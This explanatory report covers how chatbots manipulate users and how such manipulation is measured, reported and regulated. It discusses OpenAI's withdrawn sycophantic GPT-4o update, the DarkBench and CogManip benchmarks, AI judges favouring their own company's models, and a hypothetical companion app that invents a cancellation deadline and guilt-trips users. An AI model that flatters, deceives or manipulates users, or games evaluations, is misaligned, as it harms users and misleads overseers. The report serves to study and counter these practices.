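In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. The company's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

1. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.
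2. The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests it ran before a launch measured sycophancy specifically.
3. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
4. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions. It launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".
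5. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
6. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers had taken only the first of the four steps from sensing influence to resisting it. They felt that something was wrong but couldn't say what it was, and a vague feeling was easy to overrule when the numbers looked good.

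In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In the later post, it attributed the problem to several changes and added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures with it, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

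OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but it didn't say how much their complaints, rather than its own monitoring, had influenced the decision. Users were also unusually well placed to complain. ChatGPT had 500 million of them each week, and many could compare its replies with the previous week's. Ruth's app, by contrast, may have talked the same way since she installed it, and she can't see what it tells anyone else.

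OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would announce small updates and describe their known limitations. Outsiders can check that last promise by reading the release notes, but they can't know whether a tester's unease has ever stopped a launch unless OpenAI tells them.

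Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements about sycophancy with its actions. OpenAI has opened a programme that pays outsiders for reporting safety flaws, which could include some kinds of manipulation.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the replies. A developer can run one before every launch, which makes it harder to overlook a problem that testers only vaguely sense.

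For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote example prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three of these models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged whether each reply contained the pattern its prompt was designed to provoke. On average, they found it in 48% of replies, and the rate for each tested model ranged from 30% to 61%.

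| Model | All six patterns | Encouraging friendship with the user | Favouring its own company | Changing the meaning of a text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 41% | 22% | 84% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 83% | 31% | 94% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 84% | 63% | 52% | 16% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56% | 65% | 8% | 77% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 97% | 26% | 90% | 24% |
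| Average of all 14 | 48% | 77% | 29% | 79% | 13% |

The overall score also includes posing as a person and producing harmful content. An essay praising starvation diets, for example, is harmful but doesn't manipulate the user who asked for it.

The category names can also be misleading. In the sycophancy prompts, users promote conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth. A model could reject all of these and still tell users that every impulsive decision is brave, as GPT-4o did after the April update. In the friendship prompts, users ask for company, so some replies counted as dark patterns may just be kind.

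Kran and colleagues couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their products, so DarkBench wouldn't have revealed the instruction behind Ruth's chatbot.

CogManip, by Yue and colleagues, is closer to her situation. It contains 1,000 scenarios in which a simulated user asks for help with something like a purchase, a life decision or an emotional problem. Each conversation has four turns, and the tested model receives an objective that the user can't see. A judge scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

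Of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine. These four and GPT-5.4 were the most capable models in the comparison, but GPT-5.4 scored lower, so a capable model doesn't have to be highly manipulative. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, and no model flatly denied facts.

When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to push a particular choice, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points. The score fell by 1.41 points when they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. With GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted. A developer could run the same test to see how its model responds when a business customer gives it a manipulative aim.

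### When a model is the judge

A model can score thousands of conversations overnight, but its scores depend on which responses it classifies as manipulation. In an alternative set of annotations in the DarkBench appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate was 16%, compared with 30% in the main results. The pattern across models was similar, so their ranking is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

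The DarkBench judges agreed well with human annotators about harmful content but less well about subtler patterns. For sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the annotators gave the same answer 89% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.27. Most replies weren't sycophantic, so a judge could agree with people most of the time and still be bad at spotting the sycophantic ones.

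An AI judge may also favour models from its own company. Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased towards Google than the other two judges did. In CogManip, GPT-4o was the only AI judge, and one of the models it scored was GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI. GPT-5.4's low score may well be accurate, but a second judge from another company would have been an easy way to check.

GPT-4o also played the users. Across groups of conversations, higher manipulation scores went with much lower resistance from these simulated users (a correlation of −0.89). In experiments with people, Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the frequency of manipulative cues and their effect. The CogManip correlation may mostly reflect consistent patterns in how GPT-4o identifies manipulation and portrays its victims.

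Oddly, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective raised its scores for four strategies, including obfuscation and "strategic sandbagging". Yue and colleagues suggest that the model was expressing itself more cautiously. If so, a developer who trained a model to lower these scores might make it less cautious.

Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train models as well as to test them. This could reduce the behaviour DarkBench measures, but a good score on the same prompts would then be weak evidence that it had. Williams and colleagues had already seen safety training improve a model's scores while the harmful behaviour continued. A developer that trains on a benchmark should keep a separate set of prompts for testing.

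### What developers publish about their own models

Developers describe their tests in model cards or system cards, which they publish with major new models. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro reported on harmful manipulation using the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people talked to the model. These experiments give better evidence about the effects of manipulation than a benchmark can.

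But the researchers published some important results only later, in their paper, including how often the model used manipulative cues and detailed results for different subjects and countries. Someone reading only the card could learn that the model was able to change people's minds but not how often it used guilt or fear to do so. Results also differed between countries, so a reassuring result from Britain may not hold in India.

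According to Akbulut and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also refer to manipulation or related ideas in their model cards or specifications. A specification describes how a model should behave but isn't evidence that it does. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. It published system cards only for "big new launches", although the April update showed that a smaller release could change how ChatGPT treated millions of people.

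Anthropic has studied real conversations with Claude, a method that can reveal harm nobody thought to test for. But its findings can't be compared directly with those from Google's experiments or with a sycophancy score from OpenAI, because the companies measured different behaviours in different people. Readers therefore can't tell from them whose model is the least manipulative.

Developers could make such reports more useful by stating what instructions the model had, how often it manipulated people, how its effect on them compared with that of an honest version, and what result would have stopped the launch. They should also repeat the tests after smaller updates.

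### Whether companies accept reports from outsiders

Outsiders can find problems that a company's own tests miss, but they may not know where to report them. Software companies have long had procedures for reporting security bugs, and some pay rewards, known as bug bounties. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors to extend this approach to other flaws in AI systems.

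Under the proposal, a researcher fills in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. For flaws in a model's replies, the report also includes how often they occur. The researcher sends it to a new coordination centre, which passes it on to everyone affected, such as the model's developer and the companies whose apps use the model. After allowing time for repairs, the centre can inform the public.

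Companies would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. This matters for studies of manipulation because measuring how often it happens may require hundreds of automated conversations, and a company's terms may forbid automated data collection.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built for reporting flaws in AI systems. It has six required fields, and users can download the finished report or send it to several organisations at once. The researchers also examined 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they need to know the model, version, location and means of access, but most of the existing forms asked only for the model's name. Nobody has yet measured whether the new tool gets flaws fixed faster.

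A company may also reject a report of manipulation as outside its programme's scope. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Manipulation is not among the 17 named types of problem they identified in the policies. The closest is harmful or insecure output, which the policies accepted 10 times and excluded 12 times.

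Companies excluded reports because the behaviour was expected, had no demonstrable security impact, couldn't be reproduced or couldn't be fixed directly. These are understandable reasons for a security team, but guilt-tripping can harm a user without a security breach.

The largest developers do have some suitable channels:

| Developer | Security bugs | Harmful behaviour by the model |
|---|---|---|
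| OpenAI | A security bug bounty | A safety bug bounty, and a form for reporting content |
| Anthropic | A vulnerability programme | An invitation to report "model safety concerns" |
| Google | A reward programme for AI vulnerabilities | Separate channels for content violations |

OpenAI says its safety bounty may reward, case by case, reports of flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This doesn't exclude manipulation, but the person reporting it has to show that it qualifies. A report that ChatGPT is "too flattering" would probably fail, while one that identified a harmful reply, how often it occurred and a way to stop it would have a better chance. Infosecurity Magazine reports that flaws giving someone access beyond their permissions belong in the security programme instead.

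### A report a developer could act on

Suppose Ruth tells a researcher, Leila, about her app. Leila opens a test account so that she doesn't have to share Ruth's private conversations. In 100 new conversations, she says that she feels lonely and may cancel her subscription to join a walking group. In another 100, she mentions the walking group but not cancelling. Her report might look like this, with invented figures:

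| Part of the report | What Leila writes |
|---|---|
| Problem | When users mention cancelling, the chatbot tells them that a half-price offer ends at midnight. The offer has no end date. |
| System | App version 4.2 on Android, used in the UK from 3 to 5 March. The settings name the underlying model but not its version. |
| Transcript | "It would be sad to lose what we've built, and the half-price offer ends at midnight." Full transcripts with dates and times are attached, along with screenshots of the offer on later days. |
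| Frequency | The false deadline appeared in 41 of 100 conversations about cancelling (95% interval 32% to 51%) and in none of the other 100. |
| Comparison reply | "If the walking group suits you better, it makes sense to cancel. You can usually do that in the settings." This came from the same model without the app's instructions, which mentioned no deadline in 100 conversations. |
| Effect on people | In an experiment, 58 of 200 people (29%) spent part of a bonus on renewing after the app's reply, compared with 36 of 200 (18%) after the comparison reply. |
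| Policy violated | The model developer's ban on deceptive sales practices, with a link to the relevant rule. |
| Publication | Leila has not published the findings and plans to do so in 90 days. |
| Requested fix | Remove the false deadline and tell users how to cancel when they ask. |

Leila leads with the deadline because anyone can check that it is false. She reports the guilt trips separately, since even trained annotators often disagree about them. The conversations about the walking group show that the chatbot doesn't mention the deadline to everyone.

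The comparison reply helps her work out who can fix the problem. The model didn't invent deadlines when she used it directly, so the app's instructions are the likely cause, though she can't be certain because the app may use a different version of the model. She sends the report to the app's company, which can change the instructions, and to the model's developer, which may be able to enforce its rules. If the model had behaved the same way without the instructions, other apps using it might have the same problem.

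The experiment found a difference of 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 19. Leila debriefed the participants and returned any money they had spent. A reporter who can't afford an experiment could cite published research on similar tactics and make clear that it tested a different chatbot. The false deadline would be worth reporting even without evidence of its effect.

When the company says it has fixed the problem, Leila repeats the original conversations and runs 100 more with new wording that she hasn't shared. This checks whether the company has fixed the behaviour or only the replies to her test messages. If the deadline never appears in those 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

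Leila also counts how many replies explain how to cancel. In the hypothetical retest, the false deadline is gone, but only 35 of the 100 replies to newly worded requests explain how, and many of the others change the subject. Leila reports that the company has removed the false deadline but the chatbot still makes it hard to leave. She runs the same test again after the app's next update.

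## Getting findings to policymakers

Leila's second test showed that Ruth's app had dropped its false deadline but still avoided telling many users how to cancel. If the company won't fix that, Leila can take her figures to someone with the power to order a fix. Regulators and legislators can do little with the finding that people often fail to notice manipulation, because a regulator has to show that a company broke a rule, and a legislator has to write a rule that courts can apply to chatbots nobody has tested.

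They need four things from a study:

1. **A defined practice.** "The chatbot says an offer ends at midnight when it has no end date" is something an inspector can check. "The chatbot is manipulative" isn't.
2. **A harm.** Leila's experiment suggests that some people pay for a renewal they would otherwise have refused.
3. **A responsible party.** Leila's comparison points to the app's company rather than the model's developer.
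4. **A remedy.** The company could remove the deadline and show a cancellation link when users ask for one.

Evidence about whether people notice manipulation is most useful to policymakers for choosing a remedy. If people can spot a manipulative practice and avoid it, a notice may be enough. If they can't spot it, or they spot it and give in anyway, the rule has to change how the chatbot behaves.

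### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
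2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

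The ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended, such as tactics a chatbot learned from training data or from people's ratings, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the company took suitable precautions. It also protects people who see what the chatbot is doing but can't resist it, so a study shouldn't discard participants who recognised a tactic and gave in.

The European Commission borrows from consumer law to judge whether a technique distorts behaviour. Under that law, a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. Authorities should rely on existing scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life. An experiment like Leila's would be useful evidence.

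Ruth's app would probably meet the first three conditions if it were sold in the EU, but the price of a yearly plan is unlikely to count as significant harm. The guidelines give much more serious examples. In one, a wellbeing chatbot encourages someone to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack. In another, a companion app makes users so dependent that some become suicidal. The ban doesn't cover a companion that is engaging but unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

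A separate part of Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't qualify because anyone can be lonely, but a company that exploits loneliness may still break the general ban on manipulation.

Leila would do better to start with consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive specifically bans falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to rush a customer into a decision. She wouldn't need to prove that the guilt trip was manipulative or that Ruth failed to notice it.

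It is also still largely unclear how strictly authorities will apply Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the article's threshold as high and partly subjective. In early 2026, a year after the ban took effect, the Forum found that no authority had announced any action under it.

### Harm that an experiment can't cause

Article 5's condition of significant harm is difficult for researchers to test directly. Akbulut and colleagues point out that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they measured milder outcomes, such as how people invested a small bonus. Stronger protections for participants make an experiment's evidence of significant harm less direct.

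Akbulut and colleagues also argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Suppose 100,000 users of Ruth's app mention cancelling each year, and the chatbot's reply persuades an extra 11 in every 100 to renew for £40, as Leila's invented experiment would suggest. The company would take in an extra £440,000, though the experiment's margin of error means it could be anywhere from about £120,000 to £760,000.

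That total might interest a consumer regulator, but it would make a weak case under Article 5. Although the European Commission considers how many people are affected, it also requires the effect on each person to be material and significant. A £40 loss is not obviously significant harm to a person, even if ten thousand people each lose that amount.

Researchers can still provide evidence that harm is *likely*, which is all the ban requires. They could show in an experiment that a tactic changes a mild version of a decision, then use complaints, medical records or interviews to show what happened to people who made the real decision. The second step is weaker because people who come to harm may differ from other users.

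A better approach would be for researchers to recruit people who already use a companion app and, with the company's cooperation, randomly give half of them a version that doesn't guilt-trip them when they say goodbye. If that half slept more, spent less or saw their friends more often than the other half over the next three months, that would be evidence that the ordinary version was harming its users. Nobody would face more manipulation than before, although the researchers would still need consent and a plan for people in distress.

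### The research behind the guidelines

The footnotes in the European Commission's guidelines show which research reached the people who wrote them. To explain how a system might learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, the guidelines cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) by Carroll and colleagues, along with work on models that exploit flaws in their training rewards. For the example of the companion app that makes users dependent, they cite *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) by Zhang and colleagues, which classifies harmful behaviour by such apps.

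The section on children cites an earlier study by Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and others about emotional dependence on Replika. Two of the study's authors now argue that reminding users they are talking to a machine may do harm, so a citation in one official document doesn't mean later rules will follow the researchers' advice.

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Laestadius and colleagues both drew on Reddit posts by Replika users. Such posts can't show how common a harm is or prove what caused it, but they describe real people and recognisable harm. Experiments on recognition usually establish the cause well, but the loss involved is trivial. That may help explain why descriptive studies were useful to the drafters, although most of the experiments on chatbots and recognition also came too late for guidelines published in February 2025.

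### Manipulation in the code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the AI Act, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; and loss of control over AI. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must also describe scenarios in which each risk could cause harm.

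*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a definition of harmful manipulation that is more relevant to whether people notice manipulation than Article 5 is. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out long conversations, and influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect.

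A developer could test for this by measuring hit and false-alarm rates in conversations with and without a hidden aim. But the code doesn't require this test or set a pass mark, and developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. One company might treat a low d′ as a serious warning, while another might report only how far people's opinions moved.

The code also wouldn't help Ruth directly, because it applies to the developer of the underlying model, and the instruction about her subscription came from the company that built the app.

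### The duty to say "this is an AI"

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this requirement covers companion apps.

The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. Under these, it isn't enough to bury a notice in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or state somewhere on the website that its services use AI (DLA Piper, 2026). Providers can leave out the notice if AI use is obvious, but Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises providers of general-purpose chatbots not to expect to qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, though Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

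The European Commission's announcement *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents Article 50 as a way to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Article 50 should help with deception about who or what is speaking. The evidence is discouraging for manipulation in general, since an identity label had practically no effect on persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

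The European Commission had already accepted, in a footnote to its Article 5 guidelines, that a chatbot may still distort people's behaviour despite a notice. In the Commission's view, the ban can then apply if the other conditions are met, so a notice isn't a defence against a charge of manipulation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsor. Adverts that use personal data to target people must also explain the main reasons those people are seeing them. These rules don't govern chatbots, but a similar rule could require Ruth's app to disclose that its maker has told it to keep subscribers.

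Their paper is dated 13 August 2026, more than three weeks after the Commission published its guidelines. The drafters could consult the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but it tested labels on written messages, not on conversations. Researchers who want to influence a rule need to know when its drafters will stop accepting evidence, and may have to send preliminary results before then.

### How evidence entered US action

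The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law written for chatbots. *Succor Borne Every Minute*, FTC guidance for businesses, describes something very close to Ruth's case. It tells companies not to exploit people's attachment to a chatbot, "such as by inducing people to pay for more services". But the guidance isn't a law, and the FTC would still have to prove that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive.

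In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders to begin a study and didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Replika's maker wasn't among the seven, although campaign groups had complained to the FTC about Replika in January 2025, alleging deceptive marketing and a design that encouraged emotional dependence.

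State attorneys general, who enforce state consumer law, addressed flattery more directly. In December 2025, about 40 of them wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", citing reported deaths and other serious harm. They asked for safety tests before release, clear warnings, and audits by independent reviewers who could publish without the companies' approval. The signatories can sue companies they believe have broken existing state law, though the letter itself created no new duties.

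Lawsuits by bereaved families have probably influenced lawmakers more than any experiment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed and, at that stage, rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as free speech. Dinçer, speaking for the side that brought the case, said it had inspired several lawmakers to act, according to Research Money's *AI chatbots being used as friends, confidants and therapists are causing harm*.

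The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot's design was manipulative or had caused the boy's death. A second case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before he died.

Both states' companion-chatbot laws reflect these cases more than the research on recognition:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
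| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and at least every three hours | When a reasonable person could take it for a human, with reminders every three hours for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | The company must have a procedure for responding | The company must have a procedure, publish it and later report on its use |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | People who have been harmed can sue |

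The original California bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. The clause might have covered a tactic whose effect researchers have measured, in which a chatbot keeps people talking after they say goodbye by promising "one more thing". The final law is strongest on suicide, where the harm was undeniable and companies could identify a specific response.

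The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) doubts that California's notice will achieve much, for largely the same reason as Campos-Castillo and Laestadius. Neither law requires a chatbot to reveal a sales target.

### Which routes reached a text

| Route | Example | What reached a text |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative amendments | The European Parliament's changes to Article 5 | A ban that covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as subliminal ones |
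| Consultation replies | Drafts of the EU code of practice | Revised commitments, with little public trace of who prompted each change |
| Published research | The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 | Citations supporting explanations and examples |
| Lawsuits and testimony | The Garcia case | Rules on suicide and identity notices, but no rule on engagement |
| Complaints to regulators | The complaint about Replika | No rule that can be traced to it |
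| Expert syntheses | The International AI Safety Report 2026 | No specific legal clause that can be traced to it |

Legislative amendments made the clearest difference. The Commission's first proposal for Article 5 covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and that the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. Without those changes, the ban would probably not have covered an ordinary guilt trip, because text that users can read on the screen isn't subliminal.

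Consultations are open to more people. The Commission invited comments on its draft guidelines for Article 50, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* reports. The drafters of the code of practice also revised its commitments after feedback on an earlier version. A useful reply would quote the sentence to be changed, offer a replacement and attach the evidence. Someone responding to the next revision of the Article 50 guidelines could ask for a recommendation that chatbots disclose sales instructions, but making this compulsory would probably require changing the law.

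Testimony can make an abstract problem hard to ignore. In September 2025, parents described their children's deaths to a US Senate subcommittee, a harm that no experiment could have shown. But such cases don't show how often chatbots cause harm, and legislators who rely on them may write laws that focus on the worst outcomes and ignore common, less serious ones.

Expert reviews of research help officials judge whether a striking result is typical. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content, but that documented use of AI for manipulation isn't yet widespread. This conclusion mostly concerns people who use AI to manipulate others, so it is weaker evidence about companies whose own chatbots steer their customers.

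Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, also helped lead the drafting of the code of practice. People can use evidence in a text without citing it, so it is risky to judge whether findings reached policymakers by citations alone.

### Whether to regulate more

One argument for stricter rules is that users can miss manipulation. The persuasive chatbot in the book experiment steered many people who reported no bias. They had no reason to complain, ask for a refund or switch to another chatbot, so the company wouldn't lose business to competitors. Regulators could also demand to see system prompts, which users can't inspect.

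Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) adds that companies often design companion bots to create attachment and dependence, and that policymakers have yet to find an effective response. The European consumer organisation BEUC has also reported gaps in EU law. Relying on users to be careful is a weak policy when they can't detect the behaviour and the company gains from it.

Opponents of broad bans worry that they would also prohibit legitimate persuasion, such as a chatbot that appeals to fear to help people stop smoking or a charity's chatbot that appeals to guilt. The European Commission says lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as long as the system is open about its objectives and gives people accurate information. It also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which falls outside the EU's ban because it isn't likely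 to cause significant harm. Removing the significant-harm threshold without replacing it with another limit could make such a chatbot illegal.

The evidence is also thin for some practices a broad ban might cover. Trained annotators agreed poorly about which conversations contained guilt-tripping, so a company might not know whether its chatbot was breaking the law. It is unclear how much the obvious tactics add to the effect of one-sided argument, or how long their effects last. The Bennett School of Public Policy suggests that the consequences for emotional manipulation by an AI should match those for emotional abuse. That would be hard to enforce without agreement on which replies count as manipulation.

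These objections are much weaker against narrow rules. An inspector can compare a claimed deadline with the actual offer, check whether a cancellation link works, and read a company's instructions for a hidden sales target, all without deciding where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A charity that openly asks for donations would have little reason to worry about such rules.

Flattery and faint praise are harder to write into a ban. For now, it makes more sense to require developers to test their chatbots for these practices and publish the results, and to allow independent researchers to repeat the tests. Legislators could ban a particular practice once there is good evidence that it changes people's decisions, that it harms people and that inspectors can agree on when it has occurred.

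## Running an awareness campaign and judging whether norms changed

A practice can become unacceptable before any law forbids it if enough people object and companies know they do. If a companion app lost customers every time it guilt-tripped someone, the company behind it would soon have a reason to stop the practice. Awareness campaigns try to create that pressure, but they can also leave people more suspicious or more resigned without changing how chatbots behave.

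### How a campaign can change a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. Both conditions are beliefs about other people, so they can be wrong, and a campaign can correct them when they are.

A campaign usually begins by naming the practice. Ruth might feel uneasy when her chatbot says it would be sad to throw away what they had built, but blame her mood. If she knew the term "cancellation guilt-trips", she could describe the remark to a friend, look for other cases and complain in words that a regulator would recognise.

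A user who dislikes a chatbot's manipulative tactic will see no point in complaining if she assumes everyone else puts up with it. When thousands of users make the same assumption, the practice looks accepted even though most of them dislike it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and a campaign can end it by publishing what users really think.

Finally, companies have to face consequences for the practice, such as cancelled subscriptions, bad press or an investigation. This matters more here than in a campaign against littering, where the posters reach the people who litter, because chatbot users aren't the ones doing the guilt-tripping. A campaign could persuade every user in the country and still fail if no company expected to lose money.

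### Why "every chatbot manipulates you" can backfire

The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes descriptive norms (what people think others do) from injunctive norms (what people think others approve of), and a campaign can easily strengthen the wrong one.

Cialdini and colleagues tested anti-theft signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing pieces of fossilised wood. They left marked pieces along the paths and varied the signs. When a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, visitors took about 8% of the marked pieces. When another sign asked them not to take any, they took less than 2%. The first sign was meant to discourage theft, but it also told visitors that theft was normal.

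The slogan "Every chatbot manipulates you" has the same flaw. A product manager who hears it may conclude that her competitors all use guilt and that customers expect it, and Ruth may conclude that switching apps is pointless. We can't tell from the park experiment how strong either effect would be, because its visitors were deciding about their own behaviour, so it would be worth testing the slogan before printing it.

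The slogan is also false. In the test of goodbyes to six companion apps, 31% of the replies were manipulative, and none of Flourish's were. To present the tactic as avoidable and unpopular, a campaign could truthfully say that about seven in ten goodbyes got a reply without pressure, and that people who read the guilt-tripping replies wanted to quit the app.

Campaigners shouldn't hide how common a practice is. They should include the 31% figure in a submission to the regulator, who needs it, and lead a poster for users with other people's objections to the practice.

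### How "dark patterns" got from a website into law

Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and began collecting examples on a website. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining dark pattern*, points out that the manipulation lies in the structure of a screen, so every price and disclosure on it can be accurate. People who felt tricked by such a screen couldn't point to a lie, but Brignull's term let them name what had tricked them.

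Academics then sorted the examples into categories, such as obstruction and forced action, and began to count them. In 2020, Di Geronimo and colleagues reported that 95% of 240 popular mobile apps contained at least one dark pattern. This work reached officials; a document on the website of the Dutch consumer regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (2023), discusses that study and reproduces a table of dark-pattern attributes from another academic paper.

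The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a workshop on dark patterns in 2021 and published a report in September 2022. Late that year it announced settlements with the phone company Vonage for $100 million and with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, for $245 million. According to Competition Policy International's *Dark Patterns Defined* (2023), the complaints in these cases were the FTC's first to use the term. A page by the law firm Fenwick, *FTC's Aggressive Enforcement of Children's Privacy and Dark Patterns*, describes dark patterns as "once a largely academic concept" that major US privacy laws now regulate. Mondaq's *Consumer Protection In The Age Of AI Personalization And Dark Patterns* explains that California no longer treats consent obtained through dark patterns as valid and that the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interfaces.

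The documents show that the term "dark patterns" travelled from designer Harry Brignull's website to the law in about twelve years, but not that regulators acted because of it. The FTC had pursued deceptive sales practices for decades without the term. WilmerHale's *Settlement with Epic Games Highlights Continued Focus by Regulators* (2022) advises companies to learn from the case by taking complaints from customers and concerns from employees seriously, since Epic's staff had repeatedly raised concerns. Those complaints might have led to a settlement even if the term had never existed, though this can't be tested.

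The size of the fine is also easy to exaggerate. *FTC Announces $520 Million in Penalties for Fortnite Game Maker*, from EPIC (a privacy group unconnected to the game company), gives the combined total of two settlements. Roughly $275 million of that was for violating children's privacy rules, not for dark patterns.

Some critics think the term "dark patterns" did harm. ITIF's *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices Dark Patterns* (2023), from a US technology think tank, argues that the term conflates bad design with illegal conduct and leaves companies unsure what a regulator will object to. That warning is fair for chatbots too, where the term can cover anything from a false deadline to a cute avatar. A term works better for a campaign if outsiders can check whether a given reply fits it.

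### Campaigns about chatbots

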